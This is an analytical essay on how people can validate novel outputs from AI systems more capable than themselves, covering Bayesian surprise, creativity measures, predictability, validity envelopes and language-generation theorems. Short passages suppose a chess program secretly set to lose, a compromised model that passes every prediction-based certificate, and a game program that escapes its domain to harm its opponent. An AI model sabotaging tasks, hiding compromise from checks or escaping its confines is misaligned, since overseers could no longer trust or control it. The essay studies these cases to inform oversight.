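# The tradeoff between useful novelty and predictability in validating capable AI

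## Why a capable system's best outputs are hard to validate

Validating an output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means deciding whether to accept and use it. The validator may be a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis, a journal's panel of referees, or a program that tests AI-written code. Validation is straightforward when the validator already has a fair idea of the right answer, but it becomes difficult when the system is more capable than the validator, because the most valuable outputs are then ones the validator did not expect and could not have produced. For example, a mathematician who receives a proof of something nobody thought true has no known answer to compare it with.

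### Two errors and three chances to check

A validator can accept a wrong output (a false acceptance) or reject a right one (a false rejection). It can avoid the first error by rejecting everything, or the second by accepting everything, but it is useful only if its verdicts depend on whether the outputs are right.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, says human reviewers should accept correct outputs and override incorrect ones case by case, rather than trusting or distrusting every output. It adds that a log of approvals and rejections cannot show whether a reviewer does this. Suppose a system produces 100 outputs and 80 are correct. A perfect reviewer approves those 80 and rejects the other 20. A reviewer who approves 80% of outputs at random would log about the same totals, but would approve about 16 incorrect outputs and reject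 about 16 correct ones.

A validator can check a system before it runs, after it has produced an output but before anyone uses it, or after use. Before the run, the validator has only the question and the system's past record, and must decide whether to ask at all. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes forecasting AI successes and failures as its own research field, gives the example of a data team that needs to reformat messy records. The team wants to use a language model only on records where the team can predict a correct result, and to handle the rest some other way.

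Most checking happens after an output exists but before anyone acts on it, when the validator can read it, run it, or show it to a colleague. Checking after use gives better information because the results can be observed, but it comes too late to prevent harm from that output, and it can be very slow. Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019), in *Creative Outcome as Implausible Utility*, recall that engineers first demonstrated the laser in 1960, that many people then regarded it as an invention in search of an application, and that its importance for fibre-optic communication became clear only in the 1970s. A validator in 1961 could have confirmed that the laser worked but would have struggled to judge its value.

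### New, surprising and valuable

A capable system's best outputs have useful novelty, meaning that they are new to the validator, the validator did not expect them, and they turn out to be correct or valuable. These criteria come from research on creativity. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden counts an idea or a made object as creative if it is "new, surprising, and valuable".

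An idea can be new to a person or new in history. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* comparing sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but it is still new to her. Boden cares about what is new to the creator, but validation depends on what is new to the validator. A forty-year-old theorem that the validator doesn't know poses much the same problem as a new one, except that the validator can look it up.

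Boden distinguishes three kinds of surprise. An event may be improbable, like a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby. An idea may fit a familiar way of thinking although nobody had noticed that it did. Or an idea may seem impossible. Validators can usually use existing knowledge to check the second kind once someone has proposed it. The third kind is harder to validate because existing knowledge is what makes the idea seem impossible.

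Value is the hardest of the three to define. Boden says that it is relatively easy to make a program evolve images by randomly changing its own rules, but harder to state human aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to pick the good results by itself. Boden thinks science has a milder version of the same problem, since philosophers have never precisely defined the "simplicity" or "elegance" of a theory.

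### Surprise as a change of belief

Surprise, at least, has a standard measure. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, start from an observer who assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses, sees some data, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' theorem. The surprise in the data is the distance between the beliefs after and the beliefs before, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a list of hypotheses M and data D it is

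S = Σ P(M | D) × log₂ [ P(M | D) / P(M) ]

where P(M) is the probability of a hypothesis before the data and P(M | D) its probability afterwards. If nothing moves, S is zero. Suppose a validator gives a conjecture a 5% chance of being true, reads an AI system's argument for it, and comes away at 95%. Then S = 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.95), which is about 3.8. (Itti and Baldi call the unit a "wow".) A second argument that takes the validator from 95% to 99% adds only about 0.04.

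This calculation does not depend on whether the output is correct. A persuasive argument with a hidden mistake would also score 3.8 wows if it moved the validator's confidence from 5% to 95%.

The measure also depends on the observer. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that guides its search by Bayesian surprise, meaning how much a test result changes a language model's estimated belief in a hypothesis. The system proposes a hypothesis about a dataset, writes code to test it, and asks the model several times whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after showing it the result. If the model answers "true" 2 times out of 10 before and 10 out of 10 after, the estimated belief rises from 0.25 to 0.59. The finding counts as surprising because the estimate crosses 0.5. In a human study of more than 500 hypotheses, only 67% of the findings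 that were surprising by this measure also surprised experts in the field.

Earlier results can also make a later finding less surprising. Agarwal, Adamson and McCallum (2026) point out in a follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, that the original system measured every finding against the same starting beliefs, and so rewarded some findings that were no longer surprising. When they let the beliefs change with the evidence and adjusted the search to match, the surprise the system accumulated rose by about 31% on average.

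### Simonton's formula

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton combined novelty, usefulness and surprise in a single number. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, took the idea from patent law, under which an invention must be new, useful and non-obvious, and multiplied the three together. The multiplication is there for a reason. If one added novelty and usefulness instead, a reinvented wheel would come out as very creative because it is so useful, and an aeroplane made of cinder blocks because it is so original. Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, gives the later form:

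c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here p is the initial probability of the idea, meaning how readily it comes to mind when work on the problem starts. The final utility u is how well the idea turns out to work, and v is how much was known about that utility before the idea appeared. All three run from 0 to 1. An idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.2 scores (1 − 0.1) × 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.648. If v were 1 instead, the last factor would be zero, making the score zero.

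Under this definition, an idea that people already knew to be good is not creative, however rare and useful it is. Simonton concludes that creative ideas must be tested separately, because v, the prior knowledge of an idea's usefulness, is low for them. This applies to a human scientist's ideas as much as to a machine's.

Simonton defines p, u and v from the creator's point of view during problem-solving and leaves out what peers decide later. An AI system's output can be routine for the system but startling to its user, so for validation p has to be how likely the validator was to think of the idea, and v how much the validator knew in advance about its worth. Since v covers only what was known before the idea appeared, testing the idea afterwards does not lower c. Under the formula, creative ideas can still be checked, but the approval cannot be ready beforehand. A validator who has to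 decide today cannot compute c, because u is the idea's *final* utility.

Tsao and colleagues rework the formula to connect it with Bayesian surprise. They keep u and replace the other two factors with learning, defined as the divergence between beliefs about an idea's utility before and after its consequences have played out. Their example is a treasure hidden in one of six bins. Finding it where everyone expected it is useful but teaches little. The find counts as creative only if the treasure is in a bin everyone had dismissed, because it is then useful and also overturns what people believed.

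If beliefs about an idea's utility follow a bell curve, shifting the estimate by three standard deviations without changing its uncertainty amounts to 4.5 units of learning. Shrinking the uncertainty tenfold without changing the estimate amounts to about 1.8. Both calculations assume a good test. Tsao and colleagues note that a bad test can leave people rating a worthless idea highly or a valuable one poorly, the same two errors a validator can make.

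### A random string, a lucky guess and a trivial truth

A string of 100 random letters is almost certainly new in history, and the chance that anyone would have proposed it is practically nil. But it is useless, so u = 0 and c = 0 under these definitions. Its Bayesian surprise is also close to zero for anyone who already takes the source to be random. Itti and Baldi give the example of randomly coloured pixels on a screen, which stop being surprising very quickly although no frame repeats.

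In real text, too, novelty doesn't guarantee value. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 8,618 judgements from professional writers on whether expressions from human and AI fiction were creative. They compared these judgements with how rarely each word sequence occurs in trillions of words of training text. Rarer expressions were more often judged creative, but the writers judged expressions in the rarest quarter not creative about 91% of the time.

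In Simonton's scheme, a lucky guess has p near 1. For example, a gambler bets everything on the year of their birth, the first number that comes to mind, and wins. The score is then close to zero, as it should be. But if the gambler picks a number at random, with p around 0.03, and wins, then with u = 1 and v = 0 the score is 0.97, even though the gambler had no reason for the guess. Bayesian surprise handles this case better, at least until the wheel stops, because an unsupported guess gives an onlooker no reason to change any belief. Simonton's score depends on the outcome, but a validator who must decide beforehand needs reasons to expect the guess to be right, which the formula doesn't include.

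Some statements are true but trivial. Simonton's example is the product of two integers, which gets full marks for usefulness and none for novelty or surprise. If the integers have thirty digits each, nobody may ever have written down the answer, but the method guarantees it, so v = 1 and the score is still zero. The same product can have very high Bayesian surprise, because someone who has not done the multiplication has beliefs spread over a vast number of possible answers, and a trustworthy result rules out all but one. Useful novelty is also only part of what people want from machines, which is why calculators are worth having.

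### The dilemma

Champion's *Strong Novelty Regained* describes a case from quantum optics in which Krenn and colleagues used a search program to design experiments that produce entangled light. The program could use two crystals, each thought to produce pairs of photons entangled in three dimensions, so the team expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. The program returned a design with ten. Anyone who checked the design only against that expectation would have dismissed it as a bug. The physicists examined it and found that the two crystals could also fire together, which supplied the extra dimension.

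The general problem runs as follows.

1. A capable system is worth having chiefly for conclusions that its users could not have reached.
2. For such a conclusion, the users have no expected answer to compare it with.
3. Validation consists in comparing an output with what the validator expected.
4. So the validator must either reject these conclusions for failing to match or accept them blindly.

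Other papers share this starting point. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* lists outputs that people cannot generate themselves among the things they want from AI. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, assumes the problem in premise 2, that oversight has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning. On premise 3, Champion reports the philosopher Ratti's argument that molecular biologists judge the reliability of an algorithm's unexpected results by existing theory, so in practice such results do not revise the theory. The ten-dimensional state is a fair reply, at least for physics, since premise 3 describes a habit that people can break.

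Disbelief is an unreliable test of a new idea, because experts have disbelieved both right and wrong ones. They rejected continental drift, cold fusion and Linus Pauling's triple-helix model of DNA, three cases that Tsao and colleagues discuss, and were wrong only about continental drift. Blind acceptance is no better. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), an essay on institutions that hand over judgement to systems they cannot fully examine, insists that "the model said so" cannot settle a decision with serious consequences.

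Every proposed solution requires rejecting one of the premises. Limiting AI to routine work means rejecting premise 1, on the ground that speed and low cost are worth paying for by themselves. *A Banal Account of a Safety-Creativity Tradeoff in Generative AI* (Varshney and Varshney, 2023) gives boilerplate text as an example of a task that needs no creativity. Using debate between AI systems means rejecting premise 2, since debate breaks a conclusion down into small disagreements that a weaker judge can settle.

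The remaining proposals deny premise 3, and they differ in what they put in place of the comparison:

- a forecast of whether the output will be good, whatever it turns out to be
- evidence weighed against prior odds, so that expectation sets the starting point and not the verdict
- the system's own stated confidence, if its past claims bear that confidence out, together with its readiness to decline a question
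- a test of the answer against the problem itself, as when a student puts a claimed solution back into the equation (an example from *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics), or a formal proof that a machine can check
- trust in the process that produced the answer

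## Predicting an output and predicting whether it is good

A chess player facing a much stronger opponent usually can't predict the opponent's next move but can predict who will probably win. "Predictable" can refer to either kind of forecast. Output predictability is how well a validator can predict what a system will produce, and validity predictability is how well the validator can predict whether the result will be good, whatever it is. A system's outputs can be hard to predict even when their quality is easy to predict, and a validator who wants useful novelty should look for such systems.

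### Vinge's Principle

Vinge's Principle holds that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. It is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who noticed that writers have trouble imagining minds greater than their own. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues for it using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play at least as well by making the same moves. So programmers who write a program that plays better than they do give up the ability to predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

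The condition about perfect play matters because people can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no program can outplay them at it. The principle also doesn't work in reverse, since surprising moves by themselves are not evidence of skill. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) points out that a program less competent than people overall can still surprise them because it searches among options they find hard to think about.

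A commenter on the Arbital article objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through all its calculations on paper. This is true in principle, but it would take far too long. How predictable a system is therefore depends partly on the predictor's resources, and the formal definition given later takes this into account.

As a chess program gets stronger, its opponent becomes less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty. The opponent can still predict the outcome, which addresses the worry, raised in Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, that this uncertainty is just ignorance. An amateur guessing the next move of Kasparov or of an ordinary grandmaster can only pick whatever looks best to an amateur, and so makes the same guess for both. But the amateur's belief that Kasparov is stronger still predicts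 that he would probably beat the grandmaster.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

In one thought experiment, someone plays against Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, writes down a probability for every legal move. A player who has no idea which of 20 legal moves is best can assign 5% to each. A program called RandomBlue then replaces Deep Blue and picks each move at random, using the probabilities the player wrote down.

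The player now has the same expectations about the next move from either opponent, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue, which will eventually blunder.

The difference shows most clearly when the opponent makes an unexpected move, such as sacrificing its queen. Suppose the player thinks there is a 4% chance that the sacrifice is sound, and that Deep Blue would play it 90% of the time if it is sound and 1% of the time if it is unsound. The player should then expect Deep Blue to play it with probability 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.01, or 4.56%, so RandomBlue also plays it with that probability.

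If Deep Blue gives up its queen, the probability that the sacrifice is sound rises from 4% to 0.036/0.0456, or about 79%, so its opponent has probably missed something and is in trouble. If RandomBlue gives up its queen, the probability stays at 4%, because RandomBlue would have been just as likely to do so if the move were terrible. Its opponent can expect to win sooner than before. Using the previous section's measure of Bayesian surprise, Deep Blue's sacrifice carries about 2.9 wows on the question of whether the move is sound and RandomBlue's carries none, even though the two moves were equally improbable.

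This can happen only because the player cannot work out all the consequences of the rules of chess. Those rules already determine whether the sacrifice is sound, so someone with unlimited computing power would know the answer and learn nothing about it from Deep Blue's choice.

### What the reasoning needs

A chess player can treat Deep Blue's surprising moves as good because the player knows the program's goal, has evidence that it is good at achieving that goal, and is judging it at chess, where that knowledge and evidence apply. A validator who isn't sure of a system's goal is in a weaker position in all three respects.

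Suppose first that the player is only 90% sure that the program is trying to win. There is a 10% chance that someone has set it to lose, in which case it would play the queen sacrifice 30% of the time if the move is unsound and 1% of the time if it is sound. With the other numbers unchanged, seeing the sacrifice now raises the probability that it is sound to only 46%, not 79%. It also raises the probability that the program is trying to lose from 10% to 41%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a modest doubt about the goal can make a surprising move much weaker evidence of a good idea, because the move may instead be a sign that the program is trying to lose.

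Evidence of an AI's competence remains more reliable when its goal is in doubt, but it is then less useful. An Arbital passage describes a hypothetical in which people find a giant alien machine. They could recognise its metal pipes and superconducting cables as good engineering, and conclude that the builders were very intelligent, without any idea what the machine was for, but they would have no reason to switch it on.

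A record of good results is better evidence, since it bears on the goal as well as on skill. A chess program set to lose, for example, would soon be exposed by its losses. It is harder to judge a system whose results have been good so far for reasons that will stop applying. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves that a reliable model and a compromised one can match on every certificate based on their predictions and still behave differently in deployment. These certificates include accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage, which is how often a model's stated set of possible answers contains the right one. The theorem shows that such pairs of models can exist, though not how common they are, so a validator can't rule out a compromised model by collecting more of the same scores. The paper proposes certifying a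 model's explanations as well as its predictions.

The third requirement is a confined domain. In Yudkowsky's example, a novice playing a strong chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. The program's skill and goal are confined to chess. An AI system that can run code, send messages and spend money isn't confined in this way, so a validator who has seen it do well at one kind of task has less reason to expect the same skill or the same aims at another.

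### Unpredictability as the smallest reachable error

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the distinction a mathematical form. Its main example is six self-driving cars, A to F, which all perform equally well on average, at 62.5%, but differ in where they fail. Car A's performance depends on how winding the road is, car B's on how foggy it is, and C's and D's on both. The failures of E and F follow no simple pattern in either. Looking out of the window can help someone decide sensibly whether to take car A, but is little help with car F.

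The definitions start from a distribution of situations, each made up of a task i, a system s and a user u. Validity, V, is a number for how good the outcome is, and it is meant to include every benefit and cost that people care about. Expected validity is the average of V over all the situations, so it is 62.5% for each of the six cars. Unpredictability, Q, is

Q = min over p̂ in F of E[ loss( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

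The predictor p̂ takes a situation and gives probabilities for how good the outcome will be, and v is how good the outcome actually is. The loss penalizes the mismatch between them, and is chosen so that a predictor does best on average by stating the true probabilities. F is a family of predictors limited in some way, such as in computing power or the number of features they use. Q is the smallest average penalty that any predictor in F can achieve.

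A common penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Suppose that every journey either succeeds or fails, and that 62.5% succeed. A predictor that always predicts a 62.5% chance of success has an average penalty of 0.625 × 0.375² + 0.375 × 0.625², or about 0.23. If car A succeeds on every road up to a certain windingness and fails on the rest, a predictor that uses windingness can bring the average penalty close to zero. For car F, the average penalty would stay near 0.23 for predictors that use only windingness and fogginess.

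The budget addresses the commenter's point about calculating Deep Blue's moves on paper. If F contains every computable predictor and nothing in the situation is random, Q can in principle reach zero. With a realistic budget it usually can't, and true randomness keeps Q above zero whatever the budget. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the best predictor has a Brier score of 0.21.

The formula doesn't require the predictor to guess the output itself. In one of the paper's examples, a company asks a language model for a marketing speech and wants the text to be original, or even surprising. The company doesn't need to predict the words, only whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and persuade people to buy the product.

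Conversely, simplicity can make a system's behaviour easy to predict without making its mistakes easier to locate. The paper describes a program that sends every customer complaint to the same one of five departments. Its output is perfectly predictable, but predicting when it will be right requires working out which complaints belong in that department, which is the original problem. (The paper's numbers for this example seem to be wrong. It says the best possible predictor would correctly forecast the program's successes and failures 70% of the time, but the program is right on only 15% of complaints, so always forecasting failure would be correct 85% of the time. The qualitative point still holds.)

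### The validity envelope

Low unpredictability isn't enough, because "a model that always fails is fully predictable", as the paper notes. Such a model has Q = 0, the same as one that always succeeds. The paper's aim is therefore to find systems that combine high expected validity with low unpredictability, though people may have to trade one for the other. In the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents solved navigation tasks, Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable. The paper suggests that Juohmaru could be the better choice. That seems right if failures do serious harm and users can decline a task, but not if they have to attempt every task.

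For a single system, the practical question is where to use it. The validity envelope is the largest part of the distribution of situations that satisfies two conditions:

- expected validity is at least ω
- the expected loss of the predictor is at most σ

Suppose the minimum expected validity, ω, is 0.9 and the maximum prediction loss, σ, is 0.05. If a car succeeds on 95% of a set of journeys and the predictor gives each a 95% chance of success, the Brier score is 0.0475 and the journeys fall inside the envelope. If the car always fails and the predictor gives it no chance of success, the Brier score is perfect, but the journeys fall outside the envelope because their expected validity is too low. The paper's formula takes its estimate of expected validity from the predictor, so it needs the limit on loss to prevent an overoptimistic predictor from making the envelope too wide.

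Even a rough prediction of where a model will succeed can help a validator. The paper reports an experiment on reformatting messy data with versions of GPT-3, in which a small separate model, called an assessor, estimated the probability of success before the language model ran. The experimenters rejected every request with an estimated chance of success below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures, lost 1.5% of the correct answers, and raised the share of attempted requests answered correctly from 55.2% to 69.2%. A higher threshold would avoid more failures but also lose more correct answers.

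People are not very good at making these forecasts. The paper describes experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which participants judged an AI system as though it were a person. They distrusted it after one mistake on a question they found easy and trusted it too much after one success on a hard question. Their forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time. A calibrated predictor scored 0.15.

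Assessors can do better, including on unfamiliar kinds of task. In the ADeLe framework, an assessor rates how much each question requires each of 18 abilities, such as quantitative reasoning, and uses the ratings to predict whether a given language model will answer correctly. In tests on 15 models, the assessor gave a randomly chosen question that the model answered correctly a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen question it answered incorrectly about 84% of the time. The figure was 81% on kinds of task left out of the assessor's training.

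These results make validity prediction look practical, but the assessors learned from questions whose answers people could check. An assessor for open research problems would need many past attempts with reliable verdicts, which are scarce when outputs are new and hard to judge. One could train it on solved problems and hope that it also works on open ones. The small drop from 84% to 81% on unfamiliar tasks is mildly encouraging, although those tasks still came from existing benchmarks.

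A predictor can also wait for the output o and use it as evidence, which gives the forecast p̂(V | i, o, s, u). The player reasoned this way about the queen sacrifice. This forecast is usually easier to make, but it requires running the system first, which may be expensive or unsafe.

### Does unpredictability limit safety?

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Roman Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligent system's decisions, they could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the system, but the system is by definition smarter than any person. He concludes that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI" impossible, though people can still build safer AI.

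The proof repeats Vinge's Principle and has the same limits. It is about predicting every decision exactly, so it doesn't rule out predicting some of the decisions or the general result, and Yampolskiy accepts this. The paper cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's finding that the large-scale behaviour of some cellular automata is predictable, even though people can discover the detailed behaviour of these simple grid-based programs only by running them.

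The conclusion about safety also assumes that complete safety requires predicting each action, which is doubtful. If a chess server accepts only legal moves, its owner can be sure that a program playing on it will never make an illegal one, without predicting any of its moves. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which says that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program behaves well.

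Yampolskiy makes a better argument when he observes that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe and many have bad side effects. In chess, the route to victory harms nobody, so an opponent who can predict the result has predicted everything that matters. A system told to cure a disease or raise a company's profits could reach the goal in ways its users would hate. Defining V to include every side effect solves this in principle, but the predictor then has to forecast the side effects too, and some of those depend on the actions that nobody can predict. So the more things people care about, the closer predicting whether the outcome is good comes to predicting the actions themselves.

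### Strategies nobody can list

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable, relative to an observer and a domain, when the observer can't hold all of its possible strategies in mind or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. The classic case is an agent smarter than the observer. Narrow domains can prevent this, but their boundaries may be less secure than they look. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly can only draw against a competent human. It could still win if it found a way to use its own circuits as a radio transmitter, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. The example is deliberately silly, but every computer is part of the real world, which is much more complicated than any game.

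In what Yudkowsky calls *strong* uncontainability, the agent's strategies rely on facts that the observer doesn't know, and the observer wouldn't recognise those strategies as successful even when shown them in advance. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house might understand a plan to run river water over its surfaces, but wouldn't see why a sketch of an air conditioner was a good idea without knowing the physics behind it.

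This is a serious problem for a validator who relies on reading the output and judging whether it makes sense. It is also a problem for anyone who tries to establish safety by listing the ways a system could fail, since the list may leave out the strategy that matters. But the output may still be possible to validate. The eleventh-century householder could have someone build the air conditioner, switch it on and feel the cold air. This would show that the machine cools, but would leave other questions open, such as whether the refrigerant is poisonous. Yudkowsky's example doesn't rule out such a test, since it assumes that nobody runs the machine or explains how it works.

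### When the possibilities themselves are unknown

A further objection is that the probabilities may be undefined. Something is *unprestatable* if nobody can say in advance even what the possibilities are. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, develop the idea for biological evolution and illustrate it with a screwdriver. It can drive a screw, open a can of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Its uses are indefinite in number and have no natural order, and nobody can deduce a new one from the old ones. In 1265 nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection. Kauffman and Roli conclude that processes like this have no known sample space, so people can't define a probability measure or estimate their error.

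Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, hold that current AI systems are to some extent unpredictable but not unprestatable. They say that only processes such as the evolution of the biosphere and some human art produce unprestatable novelty, and they see AI's inability to produce it as a limit on what AI can do. If AI outputs were unprestatable, that would undermine the definitions of unpredictability and the validity envelope, which are averages over a distribution.

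It matters more to a validator whether the consequences of a machine's outputs can be novel in that way than whether the machine itself can be. A language model builds its answers from a fixed vocabulary, so one could in principle list all its possible answers up to a given length. Kauffman and Roli discuss a similar collection, Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. But the ways people will use an answer are as open-ended as the uses of a screwdriver.

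Kauffman and Roli's argument is much weaker when the question is narrow and fixed in advance. Nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver, but whether this one will drive this screw has two possible answers, so a person can assign them probabilities and score the forecast against the result. The same is true of whether a program will return a sorted list. Forecasting whether an idea will turn out to be valuable is much harder, because the answer depends on uses that nobody has thought of.

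## Mathematical limits on being both varied and correct

A validator who uses a system only inside its validity envelope gives up any good outputs that lie outside it. A system can also give up good outputs by producing only the kinds that are almost certain to be valid. Whether it has to is partly a mathematical question, and computer scientists have proved a series of theorems about it since 2024. The theorems concern the goals of consistency, meaning that a generator's outputs are valid, and breadth, meaning how much of the range of valid outputs it produces.

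A trivial truth adds as much to breadth as a breakthrough does, so breadth is different from useful novelty. But a generator that produces only a narrow range of valid outputs is unlikely to produce much that its users didn't expect.

### A guessing game without feedback

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, model generation as a game between an adversary and an algorithm. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all correct proofs, and both players know a list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and reveals its strings one at a time in any order, eventually revealing every string in K. After each one, the algorithm must name a string that the adversary hasn't revealed, and it is never told whether that string is in K. The algorithm succeeds if, from some step onwards, every string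 it names is in K.

In Mark Gold's 1967 version of the game, the algorithm must work out which language K is. Gold and later Dana Angluin showed that this is impossible for most interesting families of languages. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generating new strings is possible for every family that one can write as a numbered list.

Guessing that K is L₁, then L₂, and so on, moving on only when a revealed string contradicts the current guess, fails if a language earlier on the list contains all of K and more besides. No string from K will ever contradict that language. The successful algorithm therefore favors smaller sets. At each step it considers the candidates that contain every string revealed so far. A candidate is critical if it lies inside all the other candidates that come earlier on the list, so the critical languages form a chain, each inside the one before. K eventually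 joins this chain for good, and every language further down the chain is then a subset of K and safe to generate from. The algorithm looks one language further along the list at each step and generates from the last critical language it finds.

It can't tell when it has passed K, however, so it has to keep moving down, perhaps into ever thinner subsets of K. This also makes the guarantee awkward for a validator. There is a step after which every output is valid, but someone who sees only what the algorithm sees can't tell whether that step has passed. (If the list of candidates is finite, a fixed number of examples, known in advance, is enough.)

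### Multiples of twelve

Suppose that language i consists of the multiples of i, and that the adversary has revealed 12, 24 and 36. K could be the multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. Only multiples of 12 belong to all six languages, so 48 is a safe answer, while 8 might be wrong. If K is the multiples of 4, an algorithm that gives only safe answers misses two-thirds of the language, including 8 and 16. The numbers it misses are the ones that would surprise someone who had seen only 12, 24 and 36.

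In this family the loss is temporary. If K is the multiples of 4, the adversary must eventually reveal 4, and from then on the greatest common divisor of the revealed numbers is 4. An algorithm that always uses the multiples of the greatest common divisor will therefore end up with exactly the right set. The impossibility theorems concern families in which no algorithm is guaranteed to settle on the right language.

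A simple family of this kind, adapted from Kleinberg and Mullainathan, contains the integers from 0 upwards, the integers from −1 upwards, the integers from −2 upwards and so on, plus the set of all integers. Suppose an algorithm always settles on exactly K. The adversary starts with 0, 1, 2, 3 and continues upwards. K might be the integers from 0 upwards, so the algorithm must eventually settle on that set, which leaves out −1. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the algorithm settles on a set that leaves out −2, then reveals −2, and so on. The adversary eventually reveals every integer, so K was the set of all integers, but the algorithm kept returning to sets that left out infinitely many of them.

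Staying valid in this family is easy, since the algorithm can just name larger and larger numbers.

### When consistency rules out breadth

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove a general result of this kind. In their main setting the examples are random draws from a fixed distribution over K, so the result doesn't depend on a hostile choice of order. A generator is consistent if, as the sample grows, the chance that it is capable of any output outside K falls to zero. It has breadth if the chance that it is capable of every unseen string in K rises to one. A generator can't have both under these conditions:

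- the candidate languages form a numbered list, and no algorithm can always identify K in the limit from examples
- the generator learns only from valid strings
- some procedure can decide, for any string, whether the trained generator could ever output it

The third condition holds for every generator that writes one token at a time with a finite amount of computation for each, including a language model that calls a code interpreter. Kalavasis and colleagues note that later work dropped the condition, using a variant of Angluin's test to determine which families qualify. For the same families, a generator can achieve consistency without breadth, and its error falls exponentially as the sample grows.

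This definition of breadth is strict, because missing a single string counts as failure. Allowing finitely many omissions doesn't help if the generator's range must eventually stop changing.

Negative examples help. If every string is labeled as in K or not in K, an algorithm can always pick the first language on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong language ahead of K disagrees with K about some string, and the label on that string eventually eliminates it. In the family of integers, a label showing that −4 is invalid leaves only four candidates. Kalavasis and colleagues show that such labels make consistency and breadth achievable together for every numbered list of languages, and they see this as an argument for training models on human feedback.

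A validator who rejects an output provides a negative example, so a good validator can make a generator broader as well as more accurate. But the theorem assumes that the labels are correct and eventually cover every string. In the multiples game, a validator who rejected 8 because it looked unlike 12, 24 and 36 would permanently rule out the multiples of 4, even if they were the right answer.

### How much breadth is possible

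Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, require the algorithm to produce only a share of K. They list the strings of K in a fixed order and measure the fraction of the first N that the algorithm eventually produces. The lower density is the lowest level that this fraction keeps returning to as N grows. The original algorithm can have a lower density of zero. Kleinberg and Wei construct one that always achieves at least 1/8 and still makes only finitely many mistakes, and their later work raised this to 1/2. No algorithm can guarantee more than 1/2, even if it knows K, because the adversary can always reveal the earliest string that neither player has used.

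The family of integers shows how this can be compatible with the impossibility theorem. Whenever the adversary reveals a new lowest number, the algorithm can guess the next number down once, and otherwise name numbers that are certain to be in K. If K is the integers from −3 upwards, only the guess of −4 can be wrong, so the algorithm makes at most one mistake. If K is all the integers, every guess is right, and the guesses can add a lot of breadth by letting the algorithm name negative numbers before the adversary does. The algorithm never has to identify the exact boundary of K, which is what the theorem rules out.

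A generator that covers half of the valid strings overall might still miss whole topics or styles. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore measure the share covered within every sufficiently large stretch of the ordering. Under this measure, the best guarantee depends on the family and the target, and can take any value from 0 to 1/2.

The reason is that strings may become safe in layers, where each layer becomes safe only when the adversary reveals a string from it. The adversary therefore gets the first string in every layer, and the players take turns after that. The algorithm can get five strings from a stretch of ten if the stretch consists of five layers of two, but none if it consists of ten layers of one. A research field in which each discovery made only itself safe to assert would be like the case with ten layers.

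With a single ordering, one generator can achieve the best local guarantee for every possible K at once. This can fail when the strings are points in two or more dimensions, like the lists of numbers with which language models represent text. Kleinberg and Wei construct a family in which one generator guarantees a local share of 1/4 if K is a particular language, and another guarantees 1/2 if K is any of the others. For any single generator, however, the two guarantees add up to at most 1/2. Its designer has to decide which possible truths matter most. (Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, has verified the paper's results.)

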